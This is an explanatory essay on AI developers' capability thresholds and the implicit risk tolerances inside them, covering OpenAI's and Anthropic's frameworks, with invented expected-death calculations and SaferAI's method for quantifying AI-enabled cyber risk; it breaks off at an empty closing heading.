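# Capability thresholds and the risk judgements inside them

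## What capability thresholds are and how they relate to risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. The ability is usually dangerous, such as helping a person with little training make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction. Developers set out these thresholds in policies called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, defines a framework as a company's policy for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

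Frameworks cover a narrow set of dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists three areas on which developers broadly agree: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Companies handle most other harms under their ordinary risk policies.

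### The if-then rule

The core of a framework is a conditional rule. If a model reaches capability C, safeguards S must be in place before the developer releases the model or, at higher levels of capability, trains it further. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a capability leads to harm. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, use separate programs to scan conversations for misuse, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. According to the Frontier Model Forum, writing the rule in advance helps developers avoid paying for protections against abilities that no model yet has, and avoid starting too late when those abilities come close.

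OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI also promises to halt its further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

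A developer must judge whether the model has the capability, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's standard for the second judgement is "sufficiently minimize", which it does not quantify.

OpenAI applied this rule to its model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Without waiting for certainty, the company tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that fell short of the new controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September further tests had persuaded OpenAI that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, which it now judged sufficient for release.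 Between those dates, the company also announced that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that the document, which mostly dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. The wording of OpenAI's thresholds may therefore change.

### Risk, uplift, residual risk and marginal risk

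Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take this definition from international standards. Suppose that some kind of attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people. The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

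An accident with a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing 100 people has the same expected deaths per year as a rarer event that would kill proportionally more. Many people would still regard the rarer event as worse, and regulators often set a separate limit on likelihood for each size of harm instead of one limit on likelihood multiplied by harm.

A risk tolerance is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler and colleagues call it a risk threshold. Other industries have had such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI equivalent might be that releasing a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. When they wrote, in 2024,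 AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. But a company that releases a model accepts some risk even without a stated limit. In their example, it could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with a named baseline of other tools. If 2 novices in 100 could complete some step of weapon-making with textbooks and a search engine, and 6 in 100 could do so with the model as well, the uplift is 4 percentage points. In 2025, OpenAI used the phrase "novice uplift" when it warned that its coming models might soon allow people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025). Uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared,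 so a new model is not judged harmless merely because last year's model was just as helpful.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If a model without safeguards would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major attack each year, and its safeguards stop nine in ten attempts, the residual risk is about one in ten thousand a year. This assumes that people the safeguards stop do not keep trying until they get through.

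Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available tools and models already pose. If anyone can download a free model that gives dangerous help, a second model that gives the same help adds little marginal risk, however bad the help is. The Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between a fixed baseline for this risk and one that moves with the market. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady, but a developer that holds to it may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids that problem but permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many releases each add a small amount of risk and the total grows large.

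### From computing power to capability to risk

Nobody can observe a model's risk directly, so developers and regulators measure things that tend to go with it. The main measures form a chain from the computing power used in training, through the model's capabilities, to the risk.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer can forecast it before training starts, and the EU's AI Act uses it to identify which models carry extra duties. Bigger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models, so compute is a rough indicator of capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms now let developers build dangerous systems with less compute than experts once thought necessary, so a rule based on compute can miss a small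 model with harmful abilities and include a large one that has none.

Capability lies closer to harm, but a developer has to test for it, and the tests have problems of their own. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the score was contaminated, meaning that the model might have seen the test material during training. It built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and it also used expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold only after considering all of this evidence. A test score like this is a key risk indicator, a measurable signal that a developer uses in place of the risk itself, and it measures even the capability only indirectly.

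Estimating the risk from a model's capabilities requires knowing a good deal about the world outside the model. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their skill, their willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. The developer's safeguards and how it releases the model also matter. A model with an alarming ability poses little risk if only a few trusted testers can use it. Aviation regulators can draw on long experience of how aircraft fail, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so any estimate of their likelihood rests largely on expert judgement.

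Each step along the chain brings the measure closer to the harm but makes it harder to obtain. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, capability as the main trigger for stronger safeguards, and risk as the ideal basis for the decision once estimates are reliable enough. In practice, capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

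A model can also cross a capability threshold while posing little risk, so knowing only that it has crossed the threshold reveals little about how dangerous it is. In late 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

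### The judgements inside one threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give "novices" meaningful help, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Three of the words in this definition involve a judgement.

The word "novice" in OpenAI's threshold reflects a judgement about who might attack. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Far more people fit that description than are trained virologists, which makes it more likely that one of them wants to do harm. If OpenAI had written "expert" instead, a different set of models would cross the threshold.

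"Meaningful" is a judgement about how much uplift is too much, and the framework gives no figure. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the threshold for leaving it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Under the second reading, ten thousand times as many people gain the ability to build a weapon.

The word "known" mostly expresses a judgement about severity. The High level covers threats that already exist, and OpenAI describes the associated harm as a significantly increased likelihood and frequency of terror attacks using them. The Critical level covers help with highly dangerous new threats, which OpenAI says could cause millions of deaths.

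Likelihood and severity, the two parts of risk, are therefore both present in the threshold, in words and without numbers.

### Where the thresholds came from

Company thresholds date from late 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that autumn, METR published an early explanation of the idea, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published around the same time, advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular mitigations at each one, and be ready to pause if those mitigations were not in place.

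At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

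The Seoul text let companies define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other relevant factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached it. The signatories also promised to explain how they had decided on their thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government.

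Laws have since begun to replace voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind it, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. In the European Union, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act asks providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adopt a safety framework and to publish a summary where managing the risk calls for it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules and found that requiring developers to keep such a document up to date and disclose it, often in redacted form, is becoming a common baseline.

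Outsiders cannot always tell from a published framework what a company has committed to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept them.

### The question in dispute

Developers thus act on capability to limit risk, but most do not state how much risk their thresholds allow. People disagree about whether they should, and whether it would change what they do. One view is that every capability threshold already contains a judgement about likelihood, severity and safeguards, whether or not developers write it down. Koessler and colleagues go further and want developers to start with a risk tolerance, then use it to help decide where to set the capability threshold. Those who defend capability thresholds as rules in their own right reply that nobody can yet estimate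 these risks well enough, and that a clear line at an ability developers can test for is useful even without a number for the risk. Others want developers to sort models or hazards into tiers by a combination of capability, severity and likelihood.

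## The argument that every capability threshold contains a risk judgement

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon. The promise mentions only what the model can do. But it also settles which models the developer may release without the extra safeguards, and it assumes that those safeguards are good enough for the others. Both are decisions about risk. The argument runs in steps:

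1. A threshold separates models that need the extra safeguards from models that do not.
2. A model just below the line still adds some risk. One that multiplies a novice's chance by 1.9 is almost as dangerous as one that doubles it.
3. The developer will release the model below the line without the extra safeguards, so it treats that model's risk as acceptable.
4. The developer will release the model above the line once the safeguards are in place, so it treats the residual risk as acceptable too.
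5. Each of these risks has a size, whether or not anyone works it out.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers "implicitly define their risk tolerance" when they choose safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is.

When a developer judges the risk below a threshold "acceptable" without safeguards, the model usually still has some protection. OpenAI notes that its ordinary safety measures cover many harms too small to count as severe, so "without safeguards" means without the additional ones. A developer may also accept a risk because removing it would cost too much. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests that safeguards should in principle reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. A threshold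 set on that principle marks the point where safeguards become worth their cost, though the developer would still prefer the risk just below it to be smaller.

### A simple model

The size of the accepted risk depends on five quantities:

- N, the number of attempts at an attack each year
- p, the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model
- u, the uplift factor, by which the model multiplies that chance
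- b, the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards
- S, the number of deaths per successful attack

Uplift here is a multiple, not a difference in percentage points, so a rise from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100 means u = 3.

Without the model, N attempts a year lead to N × p successes and N × p × S deaths. If every attacker uses the model and nothing stops them, the chance of success becomes p × u and the deaths become N × p × u × S. The difference between the two is N × p × (u − 1) × S. Safeguards let through only the share b of this, which gives:

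added expected deaths per year = N × p × (u − 1) × b × S

The following numbers are invented. Two groups a year try to make and release a known pathogen (N = 2). Each has a 1% chance of succeeding without the model (p = 0.01), and a success kills 10,000 people (S = 10,000). The developer sets its threshold at a doubling of the chance of success (u = 2). A model just under that line, released with no extra safeguards (b = 1), adds up to:

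2 × 0.01 × (2 − 1) × 1 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year

If crossing the line triggers safeguards that stop nine misuse attempts in ten (b = 0.1), a model at the line adds:

2 × 0.01 × (2 − 1) × 0.1 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

These are averages, and in most years nobody dies. On the same assumptions, an attack succeeds about once in 50 years without the model and once in 25 years with it. A developer that holds these beliefs and adopts this threshold accepts up to 200 expected deaths a year from a model below the threshold and 20 from a safeguarded model at the threshold. The 20 grows as models improve. With the same safeguards, a model that made success six times as likely would add 100 expected deaths a year. A developer that wants to limit that growth needs another, higher threshold.

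The formula simplifies one that risk analysts already use. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the whole chain of events succeeds, times the harm that results. They estimate this first for attackers who make little or no use of AI and then for attackers who have the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply a similar formula to cyberattacks to work out the expected annual harm that companies' capability thresholds imply. They also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download, since people can remove its protections.

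The simple formula includes only the model's effect on the chance of success. A model could also lead more people to try, or make each attack worse. If the invented model doubled the number of attempts as well as the chance of success, four attempts at 2% each would cause an expected 800 deaths a year. The model would then add 600 deaths to the original 200, three times the earlier figure, even though its measured uplift would be the same.

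### One threshold, many tolerances

The figure of 200 came from the threshold and from beliefs about the world, and the beliefs did most of the work. If attackers make one attempt every five years instead of two a year (N = 0.2), the same threshold allows 20 expected deaths a year below the line. Other beliefs give other results, all with the threshold fixed at u = 2:

| Attempts a year (N) | Chance of success without the model (p) | Deaths per success (S) | Added deaths a year just below the line, no extra safeguards | Added deaths a year at the line, b = 0.1 |
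|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 200 | 20 |

Developers with different beliefs about risk and different tolerances for it can therefore adopt the same threshold, so its wording doesn't determine how much risk a developer accepts. A developer that expects many attacks and will tolerate 200 expected deaths a year can adopt the same threshold as one that expects few attacks and will tolerate only 20, and someone who reads both policies cannot tell which developer tolerates more.

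Campos and colleagues describe a relationship between the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards, in which any two determine the third. This holds only with a risk model, which in the simple formula means values for N, p and S. Anyone with those values and a tolerance can also run the formula backwards to find the threshold, as advocates of explicit tolerances recommend.

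Published frameworks usually give too little information for that calculation. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is in effect a statement about b. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the phrase specifies very little, because it would fit any dangerous capability at any level.

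Thresholds often describe the capability itself loosely too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that a threshold for automating attacks on well-defended targets may not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. In the invented example, suppose a novice would succeed 0.1% of the time without help and an expert 10% of the time. Doubling the success rate then adds 20 expected deaths a year if the attackers are novices and 2,000 if they are experts.

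Real estimates have the same problem. The cyber model of Anterola and colleagues starts from the total yearly damage of cybercrime without AI, which they take to be $500 billion. The study behind that figure gives a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate of added harm is proportional to this figure, so uncertainty about this input alone could change the result tenfold. They describe their other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions.

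### Whether the authors held these beliefs

A threshold and a set of beliefs together imply some level of accepted risk, but we need historical evidence to know whether the people who wrote the threshold held those beliefs. For example, a town that sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour permits some road deaths that a limit of 30 would have prevented. An engineer can estimate how many, but the councillors may never have asked, and may have copied the limit from the next town.

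Developers have at least tied their thresholds to risk in general terms, and Anthropic did so before its critics did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". A later version, in force in 2025, defined a capability threshold as a level of ability that signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" if the model stays under its existing safeguards.

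The policies do not specify an amount of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". For new kinds of weapon, it is more specific about severity, referring to events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It gives no probability for either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies on how well they defined a risk tolerance. All scored below 25%, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

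Karnofsky, who supports if-then rules of this kind, wrote in late 2024 that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He did not blame them, since thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving. He also expected judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance to always play a large part, however good the analysis became. His own criteria state the risk judgement only partly, because they quantify the damage but not its likelihood. He looked for capabilities that carry "a nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

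The evidence suggests that developers had a loose judgement about risk in mind, without figures. A critic who calculates an implied tolerance of 200 deaths a year has chosen the values of N, p and S. The critic can fairly say that the threshold allows 200 expected deaths a year if those assumptions are right, but not that the developer considers 200 deaths acceptable, because the developer may believe that attacks are a hundred times rarer or have no belief about how often they happen.

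### Thresholds that mark only a possibility

One objection is that a threshold marks the point at which a harm becomes possible. Below it, the model gives no useful help, so u equals 1, the added risk is zero, and the developer has no risk to accept.

Some evidence supports this argument. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies had set their capability thresholds by considering whether a harm was possible, without weighing how likely it was. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that the approach still mainly captures the possibility of harm and often neglects outside factors such as the threat landscape (who might attack and with what resources). They argue that this makes it harder for developers to justify their safeguards or judge how strong they should be.

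The objection therefore counts against the view that early thresholds came out of a hidden risk calculation, but it counts less against the claim that thresholds permit some risk. The thresholds in current policies are set above the point where a model begins to help. Anthropic's applies when a model can "significantly" help and OpenAI's when the help is "meaningful", so a model that helps a little has a u greater than 1 but falls below the threshold. Some risk also remains above the threshold. Anthropic expects its safeguards for known chemical and biological weapons to meet the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but it says it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

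Many harms are possible, so a developer that considered only possibility would also struggle to choose which ones deserve a threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Deciding whether a danger is plausible means roughly judging how likely it is.

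A rule based only on whether a harm is possible would require the same safeguards for very different levels of risk. With the invented values for p, u and S, two attempts a year lead to 200 added deaths a year, while one attempt every 5,000 years leads to 0.02. Capability tests cannot correct this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such tests show only whether a capability exists, so they cannot show whether the safeguards are proportionate to the threat.

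### Thresholds set by what people can measure or agree on

Another objection is that developers put a threshold where a test can detect it, or where several parties can agree on it, so it is a mistake to infer a risk tolerance from its position. Measurability does influence the choice, and it is one of OpenAI's five criteria. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, but for now it evaluates only research on AI itself, partly because that is easier to assess. Karnofsky asks that thresholds be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests.

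Anterola and colleagues give the clearest case. They propose a minimum threshold for cyberattack capability that all companies would share, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses their lowest line when it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model had completed it before 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues prefer this line to one set at, say, a 5% success rate, because they would have to defend the choice of 5%. They add that the line would stand even if all their estimates of harm changed.

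A threshold lets the same models through whatever the reasons for setting it. In the same simulated attack, success rates rise as the tester gives the model a larger computing budget, with no sign yet of levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts at the standard budget would fall below the proposed threshold, but it might succeed with a larger budget and so help an attacker willing to spend more. The choice of test budget therefore determines how much of that danger the threshold misses.

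When a test cannot tell a dangerous model from a nearly dangerous one, the developer must also choose between waiting for clear evidence and acting early, at the risk of false alarms. OpenAI chose to act early with Astra. Which error a company prefers depends on how bad it thinks each would be, and that is a judgement about risk even if no one attaches a number to it. Measurability also does not explain why anyone would want a threshold for network attacks, since tests can detect sharp improvements in many harmless skills. Anterola and colleagues say that their harm model explains why a sharp improvement in network attacks matters.

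Agreement among several parties is harder to reconcile with the argument. Suppose one party expects two attacks a year and will tolerate 200 expected deaths, while another expects one attack every five years and will tolerate 20. Both can agree to a threshold at u = 2. The risk this threshold permits depends on the true rate of attacks, but the group as a whole never held a tolerance for a critic to uncover. Any tolerance the critic infers is calculated from the threshold, and it may match the views of some signatories or of none.

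### Thresholds that express a duty

Some people would reject the calculation altogether, holding that a company must not help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction, whatever the odds of an attack. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines for AI to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat certain risks as intolerable in themselves, and call for prohibiting them rather than managing them.

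Most developers' thresholds do not work like prohibitions. A company whose model crosses its threshold for known biological weapons may still release the model if its safeguards are good enough, and no one expects those safeguards to stop every attempt. A value of b = 0.1 would not satisfy an absolute duty never to help with such weapons. The thresholds also use terms of degree, such as "significantly help" and "sufficiently minimize", where a prohibition would name a kind of act.

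Many duties require a judgement about risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from safety regulation that requires companies to reduce risks until they are "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". The principle sets no fixed number, but a company must still judge how large a risk is before it can say whether a further precaution would be reasonable. Koessler and colleagues likewise discuss several criteria for accepting risk, based on different ethical views, and a limit on likelihood and severity is only one of these criteria.

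A developer could hold a stricter duty, that its model must never walk a person through the steps of making a weapon. It could define the forbidden help by how direct it is, regardless of how often it leads to deaths. Teaching basic microbiology would then be permissible even if it slightly raised someone's chance of success, much as it is for a university. An outsider could still estimate how many deaths the rule allows. The developer could accept that estimate as accurate and still refuse to change the rule, because the estimate plays no part in justifying it.

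## The case for deriving capability thresholds from stated risk tolerances

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. want developers to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level with a given set of safeguards. A critic can run the calculation in reverse, starting from a developer's capability threshold and some beliefs about attackers to work out how much risk the threshold allows.

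Companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues argue that a stated risk tolerance would give companies "a principled foundation for their decision-making", and outsiders could then check a capability threshold against the reason for it.

### Tolerances that inform capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company state a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when it decides whether to train or release a model. To get from the tolerance to the thresholds, the company needs to model the risk by tracing the paths from a capability to a harm and looking for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

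Most industries apply their risk limits more directly. They estimate the risk of an activity, compare it with the limit, and add safety measures if the estimate is too high. Koessler and colleagues accept this direct comparison as a supplement, because it could reveal that a capability threshold is misplaced or out of date. They want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds because tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

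For the same reason, they think a tolerance should "inform, but not determine" decisions. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than it meant to accept, and keep the threshold anyway because the capability brings large benefits or because it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. An estimate above the tolerance might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without blocking the release. This flexibility makes the proposal easier to adopt but also weaker, since a company that wants to set an estimate aside can usually find a reason to distrust it.

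Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for stating tolerances:

- A tolerance refers to the harm itself, such as deaths or economic damage among people outside the company. A capability threshold may track an ability that turns out to be harmless.
- Tolerances can use the same unit for different dangers. Without them, a company may unknowingly accept far more risk from one capability than from another, and so spend its safety budget badly.
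- A tolerance links an estimate to a decision. A company that only estimates risks can produce an alarming number and then do nothing about it.
- A company with a finished model has strong incentives to argue that its risk is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance makes that harder.
- A limit on harm does not prescribe particular safeguards, so it stays valid as the technology changes, and companies can look for cheaper or better ways to meet it.

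The arguments about acting on results and deciding in advance support any rule that a company publishes beforehand, including a plain capability threshold. The other arguments are specific to tolerances, though Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could also spend its safety budget consistently by comparing risk estimates without setting a limit. Letting companies choose their safeguards also has a drawback, because a regulator would have to check each company's risk estimates case by case.

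### Pairing capability levels with safeguard levels

Campos and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI describe in more detail how a tolerance becomes a rule that staff can apply. They prefer to state the tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept the probability of a described event, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

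The developer then translates the tolerance into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a key risk indicator, usually a test score for a dangerous capability, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get past them. For each level of the risk indicator, the developer sets a minimum level of the control indicator that keeps the residual risk within the tolerance. If the developer cannot reach that minimum, it must halt development until it can.

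Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must secure it against theft to the third level of a published scale, to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They add that linking a score to a risk in this way remains difficult with current methods.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so Campos and colleagues want control indicators for security against theft, separate from those for safeguards against misuse. They also want a third set for evidence that a model capable of causing harm on its own will not do so. In early 2025 they knew of no method that could give strong assurance of this for large language models.

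A tolerance can also work as a budget, divided among different dangers. A developer that expects large benefits from better coding ability might allocate more of its permitted risk to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. Koessler and colleagues give an example from the US space industry, which once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three main dangers of a rocket launch. The industry later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total.

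### A worked derivation

The formula for added expected deaths, N × p × (u − 1) × b × S, shows how a tolerance produces these pairs. With the same invented inputs as before (two attempts a year, a 1% chance of success without the model, and 10,000 deaths per success), N × p × S is 200. Suppose a developer states a tolerance of 50 added expected deaths a year. If it releases a model without extra safeguards, all misuse gets through and b = 1:

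200 × (u − 1) × 1 = 50, so u = 1.25

The developer therefore needs safeguards once a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.25%. Suppose it has safeguards that let through 10% of misuse:

200 × (u − 1) × 0.1 = 50, so u = 3.5

These safeguards keep the added risk within the tolerance until the model raises the chance of success to 3.5%. Solving the formula for b gives the weakest safeguards that are good enough at any other level of capability:

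| Uplift factor (u) | Attacker's chance of success | Largest share of misuse that safeguards may let through (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.25% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% |
| 3.5 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 6 | 6% | 5% |
| 11 | 11% | 2.5% |

Existing safeguards stop being enough at 3.5. A single capability threshold shows a developer when to add safeguards, but not when a better model needs stronger ones. In this example, the developer can see well before reaching 3.5 that a model with u = 6 will need safeguards that let through half as much, and can start building them. OpenAI has a second level, Critical, but defines it by a new kind of danger, not by the point at which the safeguards for its High level become too weak.

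The derivation also shows that a threshold at a doubling of the chance of success would come too late for this developer. A model with u = 1.9 would fall below that threshold, but without extra safeguards it would add 180 expected deaths a year, more than three times the tolerance. If the developer reserved half of its tolerance for other dangers, the thresholds would fall to u = 1.125 without safeguards and u = 2.25 with them. All of these figures depend on the invented inputs, and an error in N, p or S would change them.

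Measuring u directly would be very difficult. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 28,000 people in each of two groups to distinguish a 1.25% success rate from a 1% one, and no one could ethically run such a trial on real attacks. A developer therefore needs a way to estimate uplift from something it can measure, such as a test score.

### Six steps from test scores to risk

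Murray and colleagues, also mostly at SaferAI, published a method for this in December 2025. They developed it for cyberattacks, where there is more data than for most other dangers, but intend it for biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI as well. It has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** An analyst lists types of attacker, target and method of attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, so the analyst discards the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and keeps a representative few.
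2. **Break each scenario into parts.** The parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of succeeding at each stage of the attack, and the damage from a success. The first two multiply to give N in the simple formula, the chances for the stages combine into p, and the damage corresponds to S.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The analyst uses historical frequencies and incident reports, and experts review the results. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three.
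4. **Choose the risk indicators.** Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, because they are cheap and work on many models. Trials with human participants give richer evidence, but the results apply to one model and soon become outdated. A benchmark is useful here only if the best models still score well below the maximum.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts look at tasks from the benchmark, ordered by difficulty. For each, they suppose that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given stage. They make their estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them.
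6. **Combine the estimates.** Each estimate is a range, so a computer draws values from the ranges many times and calculates the damage each time. The result is a spread of possible outcomes, from which an analyst can read off, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

Once this work is done, a developer can estimate a new model's risk from its benchmark score. To set a threshold, the developer would work out what share of the overall risk tolerance each scenario should receive, find the safeguards that keep the scenario within that share, and compare them with the safeguards already in place.

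SaferAI and its partners applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine models of cyberattacks. They did so partly to give policymakers information for setting risk thresholds. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the relevant danger, and few people know both. Murray and colleagues therefore also asked language models to play the part of experts. The language models' answers roughly matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but on one full risk model they were much more sceptical that an AI with a perfect Cybench score would help attackers. A developer that replaced human experts with language models could therefore lower its risk estimate without any change in the danger.

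Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet estimate total risk, which is what a tolerance limits, because they had to model a few scenarios in detail to make the estimates credible. They also say that the method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and that it does not account for the possibility that more people will attempt an attack as success becomes easier.

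*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* instead uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each probability depends on the ones before it, to estimate the chance that an AI-enabled threat crosses a set limit. Jackson and colleagues, who include contributors to both methods, explain that the network can represent defences as well as attacks, but a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers who then adapt.

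### What a derivation looks like with real estimates

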